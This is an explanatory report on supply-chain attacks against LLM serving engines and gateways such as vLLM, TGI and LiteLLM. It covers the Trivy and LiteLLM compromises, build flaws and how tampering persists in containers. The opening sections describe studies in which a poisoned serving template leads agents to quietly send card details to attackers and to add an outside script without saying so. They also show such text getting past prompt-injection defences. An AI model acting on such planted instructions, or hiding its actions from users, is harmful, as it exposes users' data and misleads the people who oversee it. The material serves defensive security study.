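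An attacker can also add text to the prompt that leads the model to write a harmful tool call itself. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a model with a poisoned template and asked the agent to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three other trials, which never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. They also poisoned the model behind OpenHands, a software engineering agent. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent did so in all five trials, but it also added a script from an outside address without mentioning it. Both agents were popular, unmodified programs, though the trials were few.

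### Comparison with prompt injection

Attackers can already influence a model without touching its server. In prompt injection, they hide instructions in a web page, email or document and wait for someone's assistant to read it. When this works, it can achieve some of the same results as tampering with a serving image. An attacker who wants a single agent to leak a single file, and who knows that the agent reads public web pages, should find planting a page much easier than tampering with the image.

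A planted web page affects only the conversations that include it, and its influence usually ends when the assistant stops reading it. Serving code handles every request, including those that involve no outside documents, and a tampered version can target only particular users or subjects. But one web page can reach assistants at many organisations, while tampered code reaches only those that run it.

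Prompt injection is also less dependable because it works only if the model treats text from an outside source as an instruction, which developers try to prevent. Text added by the server can sit in the system prompt, where the model normally receives its instructions. Fogel and colleagues tested this with AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office and travel tasks for studying prompt injection. The attack text normally sits in emails or web pages, but they delivered it through the template. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, since the attack was no longer in that text. Qwen3-8B complied in only 19% of cases, but its hidden instruction was less specific than the one given to the other two models.

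In another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence did cut the success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks. These figures cover only the template attack, so they cannot be used to measure how far it outperforms ordinary prompt injection. They show that server-side text can get past defences built for injection, but it still fails fairly often. Edits to responses and tool calls avoid that uncertainty because they are made after the model has generated its output.

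Prompt injection leaves evidence outside the server, in the planted page or email and in the application's copy of the prompt, if it keeps one. If tampered serving code adds the text instead, the application's record contains only the harmless prompt it sent. If the code edits the response, the application stores the edited version as the model's output. An agent's log would show the altered command but not the one the model generated. The engine's own log could contain the full prompt and the original response, but the tampered code can control what that log records.

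## How can tampered code get into a serving image?

To get code into a serving image, an attacker has to change something between the project's source code and the container that starts. There are seven main places to do it.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | The engine's own code | Everyone who uses the next release |
| Dependencies | A package that the build downloads | Every image that includes the package |
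| Build machine | Files during compiling or packaging | Everyone who downloads what that machine built |
| Base image | The CUDA or Linux files under the engine | Every image built on top of it |
| Signing and publishing credentials | The image released under the project's name | Everyone who downloads that release |
| Registry | The image behind a tag, or a stored copy | Everyone who downloads from that registry |
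| A company's own rebuild | Whatever the company adds or replaces | That company, and its customers if it sells the image |

A person reading the engine's source code could find tampering in the source repository but would probably miss it at the other six places.

### The route a vLLM image takes

Compiling GPU code is slow, so vLLM's build machines keep compiled code in a shared cache and reuse it in later builds. Anyone who could write to that cache could put altered code into an image built from clean source. According to Luu, every builder machine can read the cache, but only those building the main branch can write to it, so a build of a stranger's proposed change can't add code to the cache for the next release. The project also reuses stored image layers, and every night it builds a new disk image for its builder machines that includes the latest layers. Reusing these files saves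 hours of work, but the project has to protect each place it stores them.

vLLM relies heavily on other organisations for testing. Several partners provide the hardware for its 58 queues of test machines, and some manage it themselves. A small program on each machine collects jobs from the test service Buildkite and reports the results, so the project does not need access to the machine. A compromised test machine could report a false pass, but that alone would not change an image.

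Most tests run in a separate test image, which shares its lower layers with the release image. The last build step adds the serving entrypoint only to the release image, so tampering at that step would be absent from the image that most tests use.

Publishing credentials are the passwords or tokens that let a pipeline upload to a registry. An attacker who steals one can upload a different image under the project's name without touching the source code or the build machines. An attacker could also break into the registry, or into the private registry where a company keeps copies of public images. Deleting a bad image from the public registry doesn't remove those copies.

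### The dependency confusion flaw in vLLM's Dockerfile

In June 2026 a public advisory described a flaw in vLLM's Dockerfile, the instructions for building the project's image. NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as dependency confusion, meaning the build could have fetched a stranger's package because it shared the intended package's name.

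The package was flashinfer-jit-cache, which contains precompiled GPU code for the FlashInfer library. According to vLLM, a server without it has to download and compile that code at start-up, which can add several minutes on recent GPUs. The Dockerfile installed the package from FlashInfer's own package index, but listed it only as an extra index, so the installer could also look on PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python software. Nobody had registered the name flashinfer-jit-cache on PyPI, so anyone could register it.

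vLLM's build uses an installer called uv, which has a defence against this. By default, uv takes a package only from the first index where it finds the name, and it searches extra indexes before PyPI. It would have found the real package on FlashInfer's index and ignored any copy on PyPI. The Dockerfile turned this defence off for the whole build with a setting called "unsafe-best-match", which makes uv consider every version on every index and choose the best one.

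vLLM told contributors to use the setting when they updated PyTorch, the machine learning library it runs on. This was because PyTorch puts only its build for the latest stable CUDA version on PyPI, and vLLM sometimes needs a different build from PyTorch's own index. A thread on the project's forum, *An error in cpu build*, describes a build that failed without the setting. PyTorch's index had a copy of setuptools, a common build tool, but not the version that vLLM required, and uv did not check any other index. The same command worked with "unsafe-best-match".

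uv's error message offered the setting for cases where all the indexes are equally trusted, and here they were not. FlashInfer's developers control what appears on their own index, but PyPI lets anyone claim an unused name.

Someone who registered the name with a suitable version number could have run code during the build, because installing a Python package can execute code included in it. The build ran as root, the account with full rights over the file system, so that code could have changed any file in the image, including vLLM's own. According to NVD's entry, an attacker could have stolen all user prompts, API credentials and model data from production servers.

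Pinning the package's version may not prevent this, since two indexes can offer different files under the same version number. It is safer to record the expected file's hash as well, or to configure the installer to take the package only from one named index. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.22.1.

### Why a build-time flaw is hard to see afterwards

The Dockerfile's install commands run when the image is built, not when a container starts from it, so an attacker could not exploit this flaw by sending requests to a running vLLM server. Red Hat's notice about the flaw, *CVE-2026-54232*, makes the same point.

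A malicious package would have stayed in the finished image, and every container started from it would have run the altered files. If the project's own release build had installed the package, the official image would have included the tampered code. Deleting the package from PyPI later would not have removed it from images already built.

This also means that a version number alone can't show whether an image was tampered with. A vulnerability scanner that flags every vLLM image older than 0.22.1 is flagging unsafe build instructions, and most or all of those images may contain the genuine package. To find out whether a particular image is clean, someone has to compare its flashinfer-jit-cache files with the ones FlashInfer published. OSV's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026), a machine-generated entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists affected versions back to 0.1.0 because it has no starting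 version for the flaw, but the earliest releases probably never installed the package.

The flaw's official record, CVE Program's *vLLM* (2026), rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10 (high), while Red Hat rates it at 5.7 (moderate). The higher score is based on an easy attack that needs no special access, while Red Hat assumes a difficult one by someone who already has considerable privileges. The higher score seems more realistic for the project's own Dockerfile, since anyone with a free account can register a name on PyPI. Red Hat's score applies to its own products, which have their own build process.

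Red Hat says its OpenShift AI product is not affected. It was still reviewing how it built the CUDA images that include flashinfer-jit-cache for two other products, AI Inference Server and RHEL AI, but it had no evidence that any image it shipped was compromised.

On 23 June, the day after the record appeared, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation, though that is early for a firm answer. NVD's entry describes the package name as unregistered. If nobody registered it before the fix, the builds had no fake package to install.

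### Build workflows that run a stranger's text

TGI had a different weakness two years earlier, in the automation around its source code. GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines called runners. One of TGI's workflows, autodocs.yml, inserted the name of a contributor's branch into a command for installing a package. A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and its author chooses the name. NVD's *CVE-2024-3924 Detail* classifies the flaw as code injection, because the runner could treat part of a branch name as a command. Anyone who could propose a change to TGI could supply such a name.

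The usual fix is to pass the branch name to the command as plain data, so that the runner never interprets it. It is unclear which releases had the flaw, because the public record, dated 30 May 2024 (GCVE, 2024), describes version 2.0.0 as both affected and fixed. The ambiguity matters less than it would for most flaws, because the workflow ran in the project's repository and not on TGI users' servers. Running an "affected" version therefore did not make an operator easier to attack through the flaw.

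Wiz's *CVE-2024-3924* rates the vulnerability 4.4, or medium. No tampered TGI image is known to have resulted from it. An attacker's reach would have depended on what the runner could access. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request, but the pull_request_target trigger makes them available. A project that uses this trigger and runs the outsider's code can have its publishing credentials stolen.

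In February 2026 an automated campaign called hackerbot-claw began searching public repositories for unsafe workflows. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, warned that it was running code in them and stealing credentials. The security company Orca Security reports that on 27 February the campaign tried to attack a Microsoft project through a branch name, the same type of input that TGI had mishandled. The next day it exploited a pull_request_target workflow belonging to Trivy, a popular security scanner. Datadog Security Labs cites a finding by another company, StepSecurity, that the campaign ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted. Datadog attributes this to engineers often checking untrusted input less carefully in workflows than in their applications.

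### The Trivy compromise

Trivy checks container images for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it in their release pipelines. In late February, the attackers used the workflow flaw to steal a privileged access token from the Trivy project. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to the CVE Program's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

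On 19 March they used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The same day they pointed 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows, at malicious code. Projects that referred to trivy-action by one of those tags began running that code without changing anything themselves.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the attackers used a counterfeit build step to add the malicious program to Trivy while GitHub's runners were compiling the release. The source code in Trivy's repository did not contain the program, so reviewing every line there would have missed the tampering. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs and Linux machines, compiles Trivy from source itself, and its copy was clean.

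Aqua removed version 0.69.4 the same evening, but the attackers still had access. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that they pointed Trivy's "latest" tag on Docker Hub at malicious content again on 20 March. On 22 March they uploaded two more images, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6. Because they used Aqua's credentials, the uploads were indistinguishable from Aqua's normal activity on Docker Hub. Aqua deleted the images early on 23 March, almost three and a half days after the first one appeared.

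The attackers left traces. Burckhardt (2026), at the security company Socket, noticed that 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 had no matching release on GitHub, where Trivy's releases normally appear. The moved tags were better disguised. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how the attackers copied the original author, date and message onto each malicious change. But these changes lacked GitHub's signature, and some were dated 2021 or 2022 even though they built on code from March 2026.

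People who ran the malicious version had little reason to suspect it, because the scan still produced its usual report while the added program collected cloud credentials, registry passwords and other secrets from the machine. Scanning the malicious image for vulnerabilities would not have helped much. Docker points out that such scans look for known flaws in an image's contents, and here the attackers had stolen publishing access.

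The European Commission was among the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through Trivy on 19 March, the day of the malicious release. The Commission had received a compromised version through its normal software updates. The first alerts came on 24 March, and the Commission secured the key the next day. The attackers copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content.

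The Trivy incident matters to serving engines because release pipelines run scanners like it in places where they can reach publishing credentials. If a project scans its image and uploads it in the same job, a compromised scanner can steal the credentials needed to replace that image. None of the stolen data in these accounts came from prompts. Boost Security found that a security-testing job at the LiteLLM gateway project, which installed Trivy, had access to more than 230 secrets, including passwords for PyPI and Docker Hub. Attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages five days after the first malicious Trivy release, but the logs that Boost Security examined showed only a clean version of Trivy, so the link remains a hypothesis.

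A project can limit the damage by running the scanner in a separate job that has no publishing credentials. It can also pin the scanner so that a moved tag cannot affect the pipeline. Aqua recommends pinning GitHub components by their full commit hash, and Docker recommends pinning images by digest. If a credential has already leaked, Docker advises revoking all the old credentials before issuing new ones, a step Aqua got wrong in March.

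### When a company rebuilds the image

A company can avoid some of these risks by building its own images from source. Docker does this for its hardened version of Trivy, and when it learned of the compromise, it blocked automatic updates to the bad release. Aqua's commercial product was also unaffected, because the company builds it separately and adopts new open-source code only after a delay and a security review.

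Rebuilding a serving engine is a larger job. Red Hat (2026) describes building vLLM's entire dependency tree from source, with a separate build for each type of accelerator it supports. In one case, the xFormers library shipped without its code for AMD GPUs, and nobody noticed until it crashed on AMD's MI300X chips weeks later. The omission was an accident, but an added component that caused no crash could have gone unnoticed for longer.

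A company that starts from vLLM's Dockerfile also copies any mistakes in it. A vLLM forum thread, *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*, reproduces an older Dockerfile that sets "unsafe-best-match" for every installation that follows. The fix in vLLM 0.22.1 does not change copies saved earlier, and a company may keep one for years because it contains local changes. Anyone who maintains such a copy should search it for that setting and for extra package indexes, and check whether a stranger could still register the name of any package meant to come from a private index on PyPI.

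## What happened when an AI gateway's official images were replaced?

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, twice in 2026. In March they compromised only the Python package, not the official Docker image. In October they took over the project's release pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish a malicious image under LiteLLM's name. Other organisations sent prompts through gateways running that image, but the malware seems to have been designed to steal their credentials.

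### The packages of March 2026

On 24 March, attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway server, so the code ran when the gateway loaded. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, a settings file that can include commands and that Python reads every time it starts. On a machine with that version installed, starting Python for any purpose ran the malware.

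Datadog Security Labs reports that the code collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud and database credentials, Kubernetes and Docker settings, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and build-system secrets. It encrypted this data and sent it out, then installed a background service, named to look like a system monitor, that repeatedly checked an outside server for more code to run. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* adds that the two versions sent their data to different servers, one with an address imitating LiteLLM's, and that the malware could also use Kubernetes to maintain its access.

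G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the packages, which were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, or two to three hours according to some reports. The damage took months to measure, and in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). One employee's password could be enough to put a company's domain in the archive, so its presence there does not mean that the attackers got into that company's network.

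LiteLLM believed that the attackers got in through the compromised Trivy scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the latest version of Trivy. LiteLLM told customers in its *Security Update* (2026) that the official Docker image was unaffected. The image's build pinned its dependencies to fixed versions and did not use the compromised PyPI packages. LiteLLM also checked its main source code and found nothing malicious.

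Pinning protected the image from a bad package, but it would not have stopped someone from uploading a different image. The job that ran Trivy also had access to the project's Docker Hub password. If the attackers stole that password too, the image stayed clean partly because they didn't use it.

### A stronger pipeline

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases and announced a new pipeline on 30 March. Version 1.83.0 was the first safe version to come out of it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in a German trade magazine, lists the new protections:

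- releases ran through a private repository;
- PyPI accepted uploads through trusted publishing, which relies on the identity of an approved workflow instead of a stored password;
- Docker tags could not be changed once published;
- the pipeline signed every image;
- only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish a release.

LiteLLM also hired an outside company, Veria Labs, to audit the gateway, and began paying researchers who reported vulnerabilities.

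These measures were sensible responses to the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded packages from outside the normal release process. They offered less protection against someone who controlled the pipeline itself. Trusted publishing would accept that person's package, and the pipeline would sign their image. Fixed tags would protect old versions, but the attacker could publish a new one. The "latest" tag can't be fixed, because it has to move with each release to be useful.

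### The key that nobody revoked

Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Mateo Wang, an engineer there, trace the October compromise to a master key that appeared in a public repository in May (*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, 2026). The Hacker News reproduces their timeline in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

On 27 May someone added a configuration file to a public LiteLLM repository. The file contained the master key to one installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

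An attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token, a credential that lets a program act for a GitHub user, so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so taking it gave the attacker an owner's access to every repository in the organisation. A token limited to proposing changes would have been far less useful to the attacker.

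That evening the attacker used this access to collect more credentials. They added workflows to temporary branches of two repositories, and these sent two engineers' GitHub tokens to an outside address. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. They now held three people's tokens, and published nothing for another eleven days.

### The release of 21 October

A LiteLLM release normally needed one authorised engineer to start it and the office account to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had the tokens of two engineers.

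The old approval rule would have been another obstacle. But the attacker also had an owner's token and used it to override branch protection, the setting that stops people from changing important code without review. They might have been able to remove the approval rule in the same way.

The pipeline took LiteLLM's source code from the repository BerriAI/litellm. The attacker changed the address to Berri-AI/litellm, a repository of their own whose name differed by one hyphen. The pipeline then built, signed and published the code from there. This meant the attacker did not have to hide anything in LiteLLM's own source, and IT-Administrator reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub does not contain the malware.

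| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and switches the pipeline to the lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the images on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, of the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
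| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 13:51 | The images on GitHub's registry become inaccessible |
| 14:20 | The last Docker Hub tags no longer lead to the malicious image |

Deleting the run records left LiteLLM's investigators with fewer logs, but some evidence remained. According to Socket's analysis, which Help Net Security summarises, the container image's build records still listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. Anyone who compared that name carefully with the real one could have seen that the image came from the wrong place.

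### Two accounts of the cause

Some news coverage gives a different cause because it follows what LiteLLM said on the day. The company first believed that the attacker had broken into an internal LiteLLM gateway, which was open to the internet and had an unexpected user account. It suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched vulnerability. It thought the attacker had then found the engineers' GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs, because the gateway had recorded responses from the coding agent Claude Code, which sometimes included a user's token.

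LiteLLM has kept that account online with a warning that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete, and calls the 23 October analysis the canonical record. According to that analysis, the owner's token came from the Agent Platform's configuration, and the other two tokens came from the workflows the attacker ran on 10 October. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both published the earlier explanation, so their reports are more useful for the exposure times and the malware than for the cause.

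### Who downloaded it

On Docker Hub, the tags v1.107.0, latest, main-latest and main-stable pointed to the malicious image for a little over two and a half hours. Someone who chose main-stable as the more cautious option would have received the same malware as someone who chose latest. *LiteLLM compromesso*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that the same tags on GitHub's registry pointed to malicious images for just over two hours. Those images included the standard version, one with database support, and one that runs without full administrator rights.

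Operators who had pinned an earlier version or digest did not get the bad image. LiteLLM says all earlier versions were safe, as was the private release for its paying enterprise customers. The pinned dependencies that had mattered in March did not protect people who followed a moving tag in October, because the project's own code came from the wrong repository.

According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, Wiz used public download data to estimate about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. This is not a count of victims, because one company's build system can download a package many times, and automated mirrors and security scanners also download new packages. The estimate also excludes the Docker images, for which there is no comparable figure.

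Socket estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week. At an even rate, that would mean about 235,000 downloads while the bad package was on PyPI. Wiz's figure would be about a fifth of that total, with the rest going to older versions. This is only a rough guide because traffic varies during the day, but it suggests that most automated installations had pinned their version or had not yet checked for a new one.

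TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies detected the attack within six minutes of publication. Machluf's report came 20 minutes after the images appeared. LiteLLM then took another two hours and 14 minutes to clear the Docker Hub tags, so somebody outside the company knew about the attack for nearly all of the exposure. PyPI responded faster, 77 minutes after the report, and could quarantine the package centrally.

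### What the October malware took

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two programs, one that steals credentials and one that gives the attacker continuing access. Both used Python's start-up files, as one of the March versions had. The attacker added three files, cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py, to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* notes that the malware ran even if no application loaded LiteLLM.

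TecnoAndroid and Help Net Security give long lists of what the first program searched for:

- credentials for AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Kubernetes and Docker;
- login files for the AI tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor;
- the AI provider keys and model settings in a LiteLLM gateway's database;
- credentials for Git, GitHub, PyPI, npm (the main index for JavaScript packages) and build systems;
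- SSH, GPG and TLS keys, and .env files, in which developers often keep passwords;
- browser logins, cookies, payment details and browsing history;
- environment variables, command and application histories, and details of the system and its network.

Much of this would be on a developer's laptop rather than in a gateway container, which has no browser. In a container, the most valuable items would probably be the environment variables and the database. According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz found that the malware queried the table where LiteLLM stores its credentials for outside AI providers. An organisation that kept all its provider keys in one gateway could therefore have them all stolen at once.

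The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The second program checked a reference on GitHub every hour, downloaded Python code from an outside server and ran it. This let the attacker send new instructions to an infected machine without publishing another version of LiteLLM.

It took the attacker no more than about four and a half hours to start trying out stolen AWS keys and checking which AI models each key could reach. Wiz connected this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on someone else's cloud account and leave the victim with the bill.

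Checking for the malware could set it off, because the usual command for inspecting a Python package starts Python. LiteLLM advised people to first delete the malicious files from the command line, then stop the background program, and preferably rebuild the environment with version 1.106.2. It also warned that a machine might still be compromised even if the files were not found. Anyone who had installed 1.107.0 also had to replace their credentials, because updating the package would not recover anything already stolen.

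### Did anyone record prompts?

Neither payload seems to have recorded prompts as they passed through the gateway. In LiteLLM's summary, the October malware "steals credentials and loads remote-code execution tools". Datadog reports that the March malware likewise stole secrets and then set up a way to deliver more code. Neither account describes copying or altering live prompts or responses.

That is good evidence about the code in the packages, but it can't show what happened on every infected machine. Both payloads could fetch more code, which may have differed between victims. An attacker could have used the October loader to install a prompt recorder on a few gateways that looked interesting. There is no sign that this happened, but an analysis of version 1.107.0 alone would not reveal it.

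The October malware was certainly in a position to intercept prompts and outputs. Python runs its start-up files in the same process as the application, before the application's own code, so the malware was already active when an infected gateway began to load. Code running at that point could replace the functions that receive requests and return responses. The attacker could then have recorded every conversation, changed a model's answer, or edited a tool call before an agent carried it out, as the malicious routers in Liu and colleagues' study did.

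The malware may still have taken some conversation text along with the credentials, because it collected application histories, and an AI tool's history can contain prompts. A gateway's database or logs may also hold old conversations if the operator chose to keep them. An attacker with a stolen database password and a way to reach the database could read conversations from long before the malicious release, while a recorder installed on 21 October could only have captured new ones.

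Gateway logs can also hold credentials. LiteLLM disclosed a separate fault, dated 18 March, in which its own logging could copy request headers, including API keys in plain text, into usage records and traces. No attacker was involved, but people with access to those records could see keys that the gateway was supposed to protect.

Credentials were probably worth more to this attacker than prompts. A cloud key is only a few dozen characters long and is valuable immediately, while prompts arrive slowly and someone has to search them for anything useful. The attacker could also expect the release to be taken down within hours, as had happened in March. But a state that wanted to read one ministry's conversations would gain little from an easily detected program that searched every infected machine for browser cookies.

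### From a gateway to a serving engine

No step from the leaked key to the moved tags depended on LiteLLM being a gateway. A serving engine's project also has engineers with powerful tokens, a pipeline that can publish official images, and users who download "latest". vLLM's safeguards differ, and there is no evidence that it has the same weaknesses, but an attacker who gained the same control over its pipeline could publish a malicious vLLM image in the same way.

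The start-up files would also work in vLLM, because each of its Python processes would normally load them as it started. In Triton, they would affect only the parts that run Python, such as its Python backend, but this could still be enough to read requests.

According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, a gateway stores the keys for every AI provider an organisation uses. A serving engine running a local model doesn't need OpenAI's or Anthropic's keys, so the October malware would probably have taken less from it.

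A tampered gateway exposes more traffic than a tampered engine because it handles conversations with every model behind it, while the engine handles only requests for the models it runs. However, tampering with the engine gives an attacker control over the model's calculations. Substituting another model is easier at a gateway, which can send the request elsewhere, than inside an engine with only one model loaded.

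An operator can also isolate a serving engine more strictly than a gateway. A gateway that uses outside models must be able to reach the internet, and one more connection may not stand out among thousands. An engine with its weights already on disk can often run without internet access. Cutting off that access would have kept the October malware from sending stolen data to the attacker's address and from downloading more code, but the malware would still have run.

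Outsiders may not notice an attack on container images alone as quickly as they noticed the October release. LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI seven minutes before the images did, and security companies examine new PyPI packages within minutes. An attacker who replaced only a container image would leave no suspicious package for them to find. People do watch Docker Hub, as Socket did in the Trivy case, but if a tampered image arrived alongside a genuine vLLM release, there would be no bad package or missing release to reveal it.

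Many organisations run LiteLLM in front of their own vLLM servers. After the October release, the attacker's code could read their conversations with locally hosted models, even though every vLLM image was genuine. An operator who had verified the engine and its weights but let the gateway follow the "main-stable" tag would still have sent every prompt through that code.

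## Why does access through a serving container last?

LiteLLM removed the last malicious tags from Docker Hub after about two and a half hours, but any container already started from the image would have kept running the attacker's code. Serving containers can run for a long time, because they take minutes to start and operators have no reason to stop them while requests keep arriving. How long the access lasts also depends on what the attacker changed. A restart removes code that exists only in memory, but it doesn't remove code in the image or files in a mounted folder, or stop the attacker from using a password they have already copied.

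### What happens when a serving engine starts

Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, measured how vLLM starts and divided the work into six steps:

1. set up the software environment, the API server and the worker process;
2. load the tokenizer;
3. load the weights onto the GPU;
4. compile the model's operations into faster GPU code;
5. run a dummy request to find out how much GPU memory is left for the KV cache;
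6. record the sequence of GPU operations, so that the engine can replay it with less overhead.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this took about 20 seconds on an NVIDIA H100. A faster GPU would barely shorten it, because the first four steps depend mainly on the CPU.

The test conditions favoured a quick start. The weights were already in main memory, an earlier run had left its compiled code on disk, and the measurement did not include downloading the image. An image with CUDA, PyTorch and precompiled GPU code is often several gigabytes, so a machine without a copy may take minutes longer to start.

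*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times for larger models. Start-up took around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Once a server was ready, it began answering in less than a second. For one model with 30 billion parameters, vLLM took 107 seconds to start and SGLang took 141. Both spent 58 of those seconds setting up the model and loading its weights.

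### Why operators leave servers running

Most containers have much shorter lives than serving containers. According to Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report*, which draws on data from the security company's customers, 74% of containers last five minutes or less and 60% last one minute or less. Only a fraction of the shortest-lived ones end because of errors. Many run a test, process a batch of data or answer a single request, and then stop.

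Sysdig gives no separate lifetime figure for model servers, but their start-up times show that they must run longer than most containers. A server for a model with more than 400 billion parameters needs about five minutes before it can answer its first request, and three-quarters of ordinary containers would have finished by then.

Besides the start-up delay, stopping a server empties the KV cache, so the engine has to process long shared prompts again. It also cuts off any answers in progress unless the operator first lets them finish. An organisation that has bought or reserved its GPUs saves no money by leaving them idle. Providers that share GPUs among many models have more reason to stop a server, and Yuan and colleagues describe them loading less popular models only when a request arrives. Their containers probably run for less time than those of a company that runs one model for its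 staff.

A server that runs for weeks probably does so because it works and nobody has scheduled a restart. Start-up time alone doesn't explain it. Restarting a server for a 70-billion-parameter model once a day would take 160 seconds, or about 0.2% of the day, and users would notice nothing if a second server took over during the restart.

Old versions stay in use for similar reasons. Kabakibo and colleagues looked at three months of vLLM package downloads in 2025 and found about 1.3 million of version 0.10 and about 30,000 of version 0.3, which dates from early 2024. Automated systems account for many downloads, so the counts are an imperfect measure, but some people were evidently installing a version that lacked more than a year of security fixes.

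### What a restart, a rebuild and new keys remove

An attacker's changes can be in the image, in a running process's memory, or outside the container in mounted folders and stolen credentials. The table compares three remedies. A restart means starting new containers from the same image. A rebuild means making a clean image and starting every container from it. New keys means issuing new credentials and cancelling the old ones.

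| What the attacker has | After a restart | After a rebuild | After new keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the image | Comes back | Gone | Still there |
| Changes in a running process | Gone | Gone | Still there |
| Files in mounted folders or caches | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Stolen credentials | Still work | Still work | Useless |

None of the three recovers prompts that the attacker has already copied.

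Every container started from a tampered image runs the attacker's code, including those the cluster starts automatically. Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20 times the average load in several public records of language-model traffic. A cluster that adds servers to handle such a peak would also add copies of the tampered code.

Correcting the tag in the registry may not help a machine that has already downloaded the image. By default, Kubernetes reuses a local copy of an image with a version tag and does not check whether the tag now points to a different image. An operator who pinned the digest of a tampered image would get that image every time.

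Rebuilding the image doesn't always remove the attacker's code. If the code came from a malicious package, a build that downloads the same package will include it again. A build that reuses stored layers can also copy the tampered files without downloading anything. The operator therefore has to know how the code got in, or rebuild from sources and layers that predate the attack.

**Changes in a running process.** An attacker who breaks into a running server can replace its functions in memory without altering any file. These changes disappear when the process ends, but some actions that look like a restart don't end it. vLLM's sleep mode, for example, lets a server free its GPU memory and later resume without starting from scratch. The attacker's code would still be in the process when it resumed.

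Docker's restart command ends the process but starts the same container again, so any files changed inside it remain. Creating a new container from the image discards those changes. The cluster software normally does this automatically, but someone running Docker by hand has to remember to do it.

**Files outside the image.** Operators connect folders to a container so that it doesn't have to download weights or compile GPU code at every start. In tests by Kabakibo and colleagues, the step that loads or compiles this code took 3 to 6 seconds with a filled cache and 11 to 21 seconds without one. An operator who suspects tampering can therefore delete the compiled-code cache and lose well under a minute at the next start, though models larger than the study's maximum of 32 billion parameters may take longer. The time saved by keeping the cache isn't worth the risk, because an altered cache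 file may be able to run code in the engine.

The folder of downloaded models is harder to clean because it can hold hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM is supposed to ignore Python code that comes with a model unless the operator allows it, but this protection has failed several times. According to the Nixpkgs Security Tracker, versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 could run such code without permission while the server started. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* describes a second flaw, present until version 0.18.0, in which two of vLLM's own files ignored the operator's refusal to allow such code. A third, in NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), lasted until version 0.22.0 and involved a security check that Python skips in its optimised mode.

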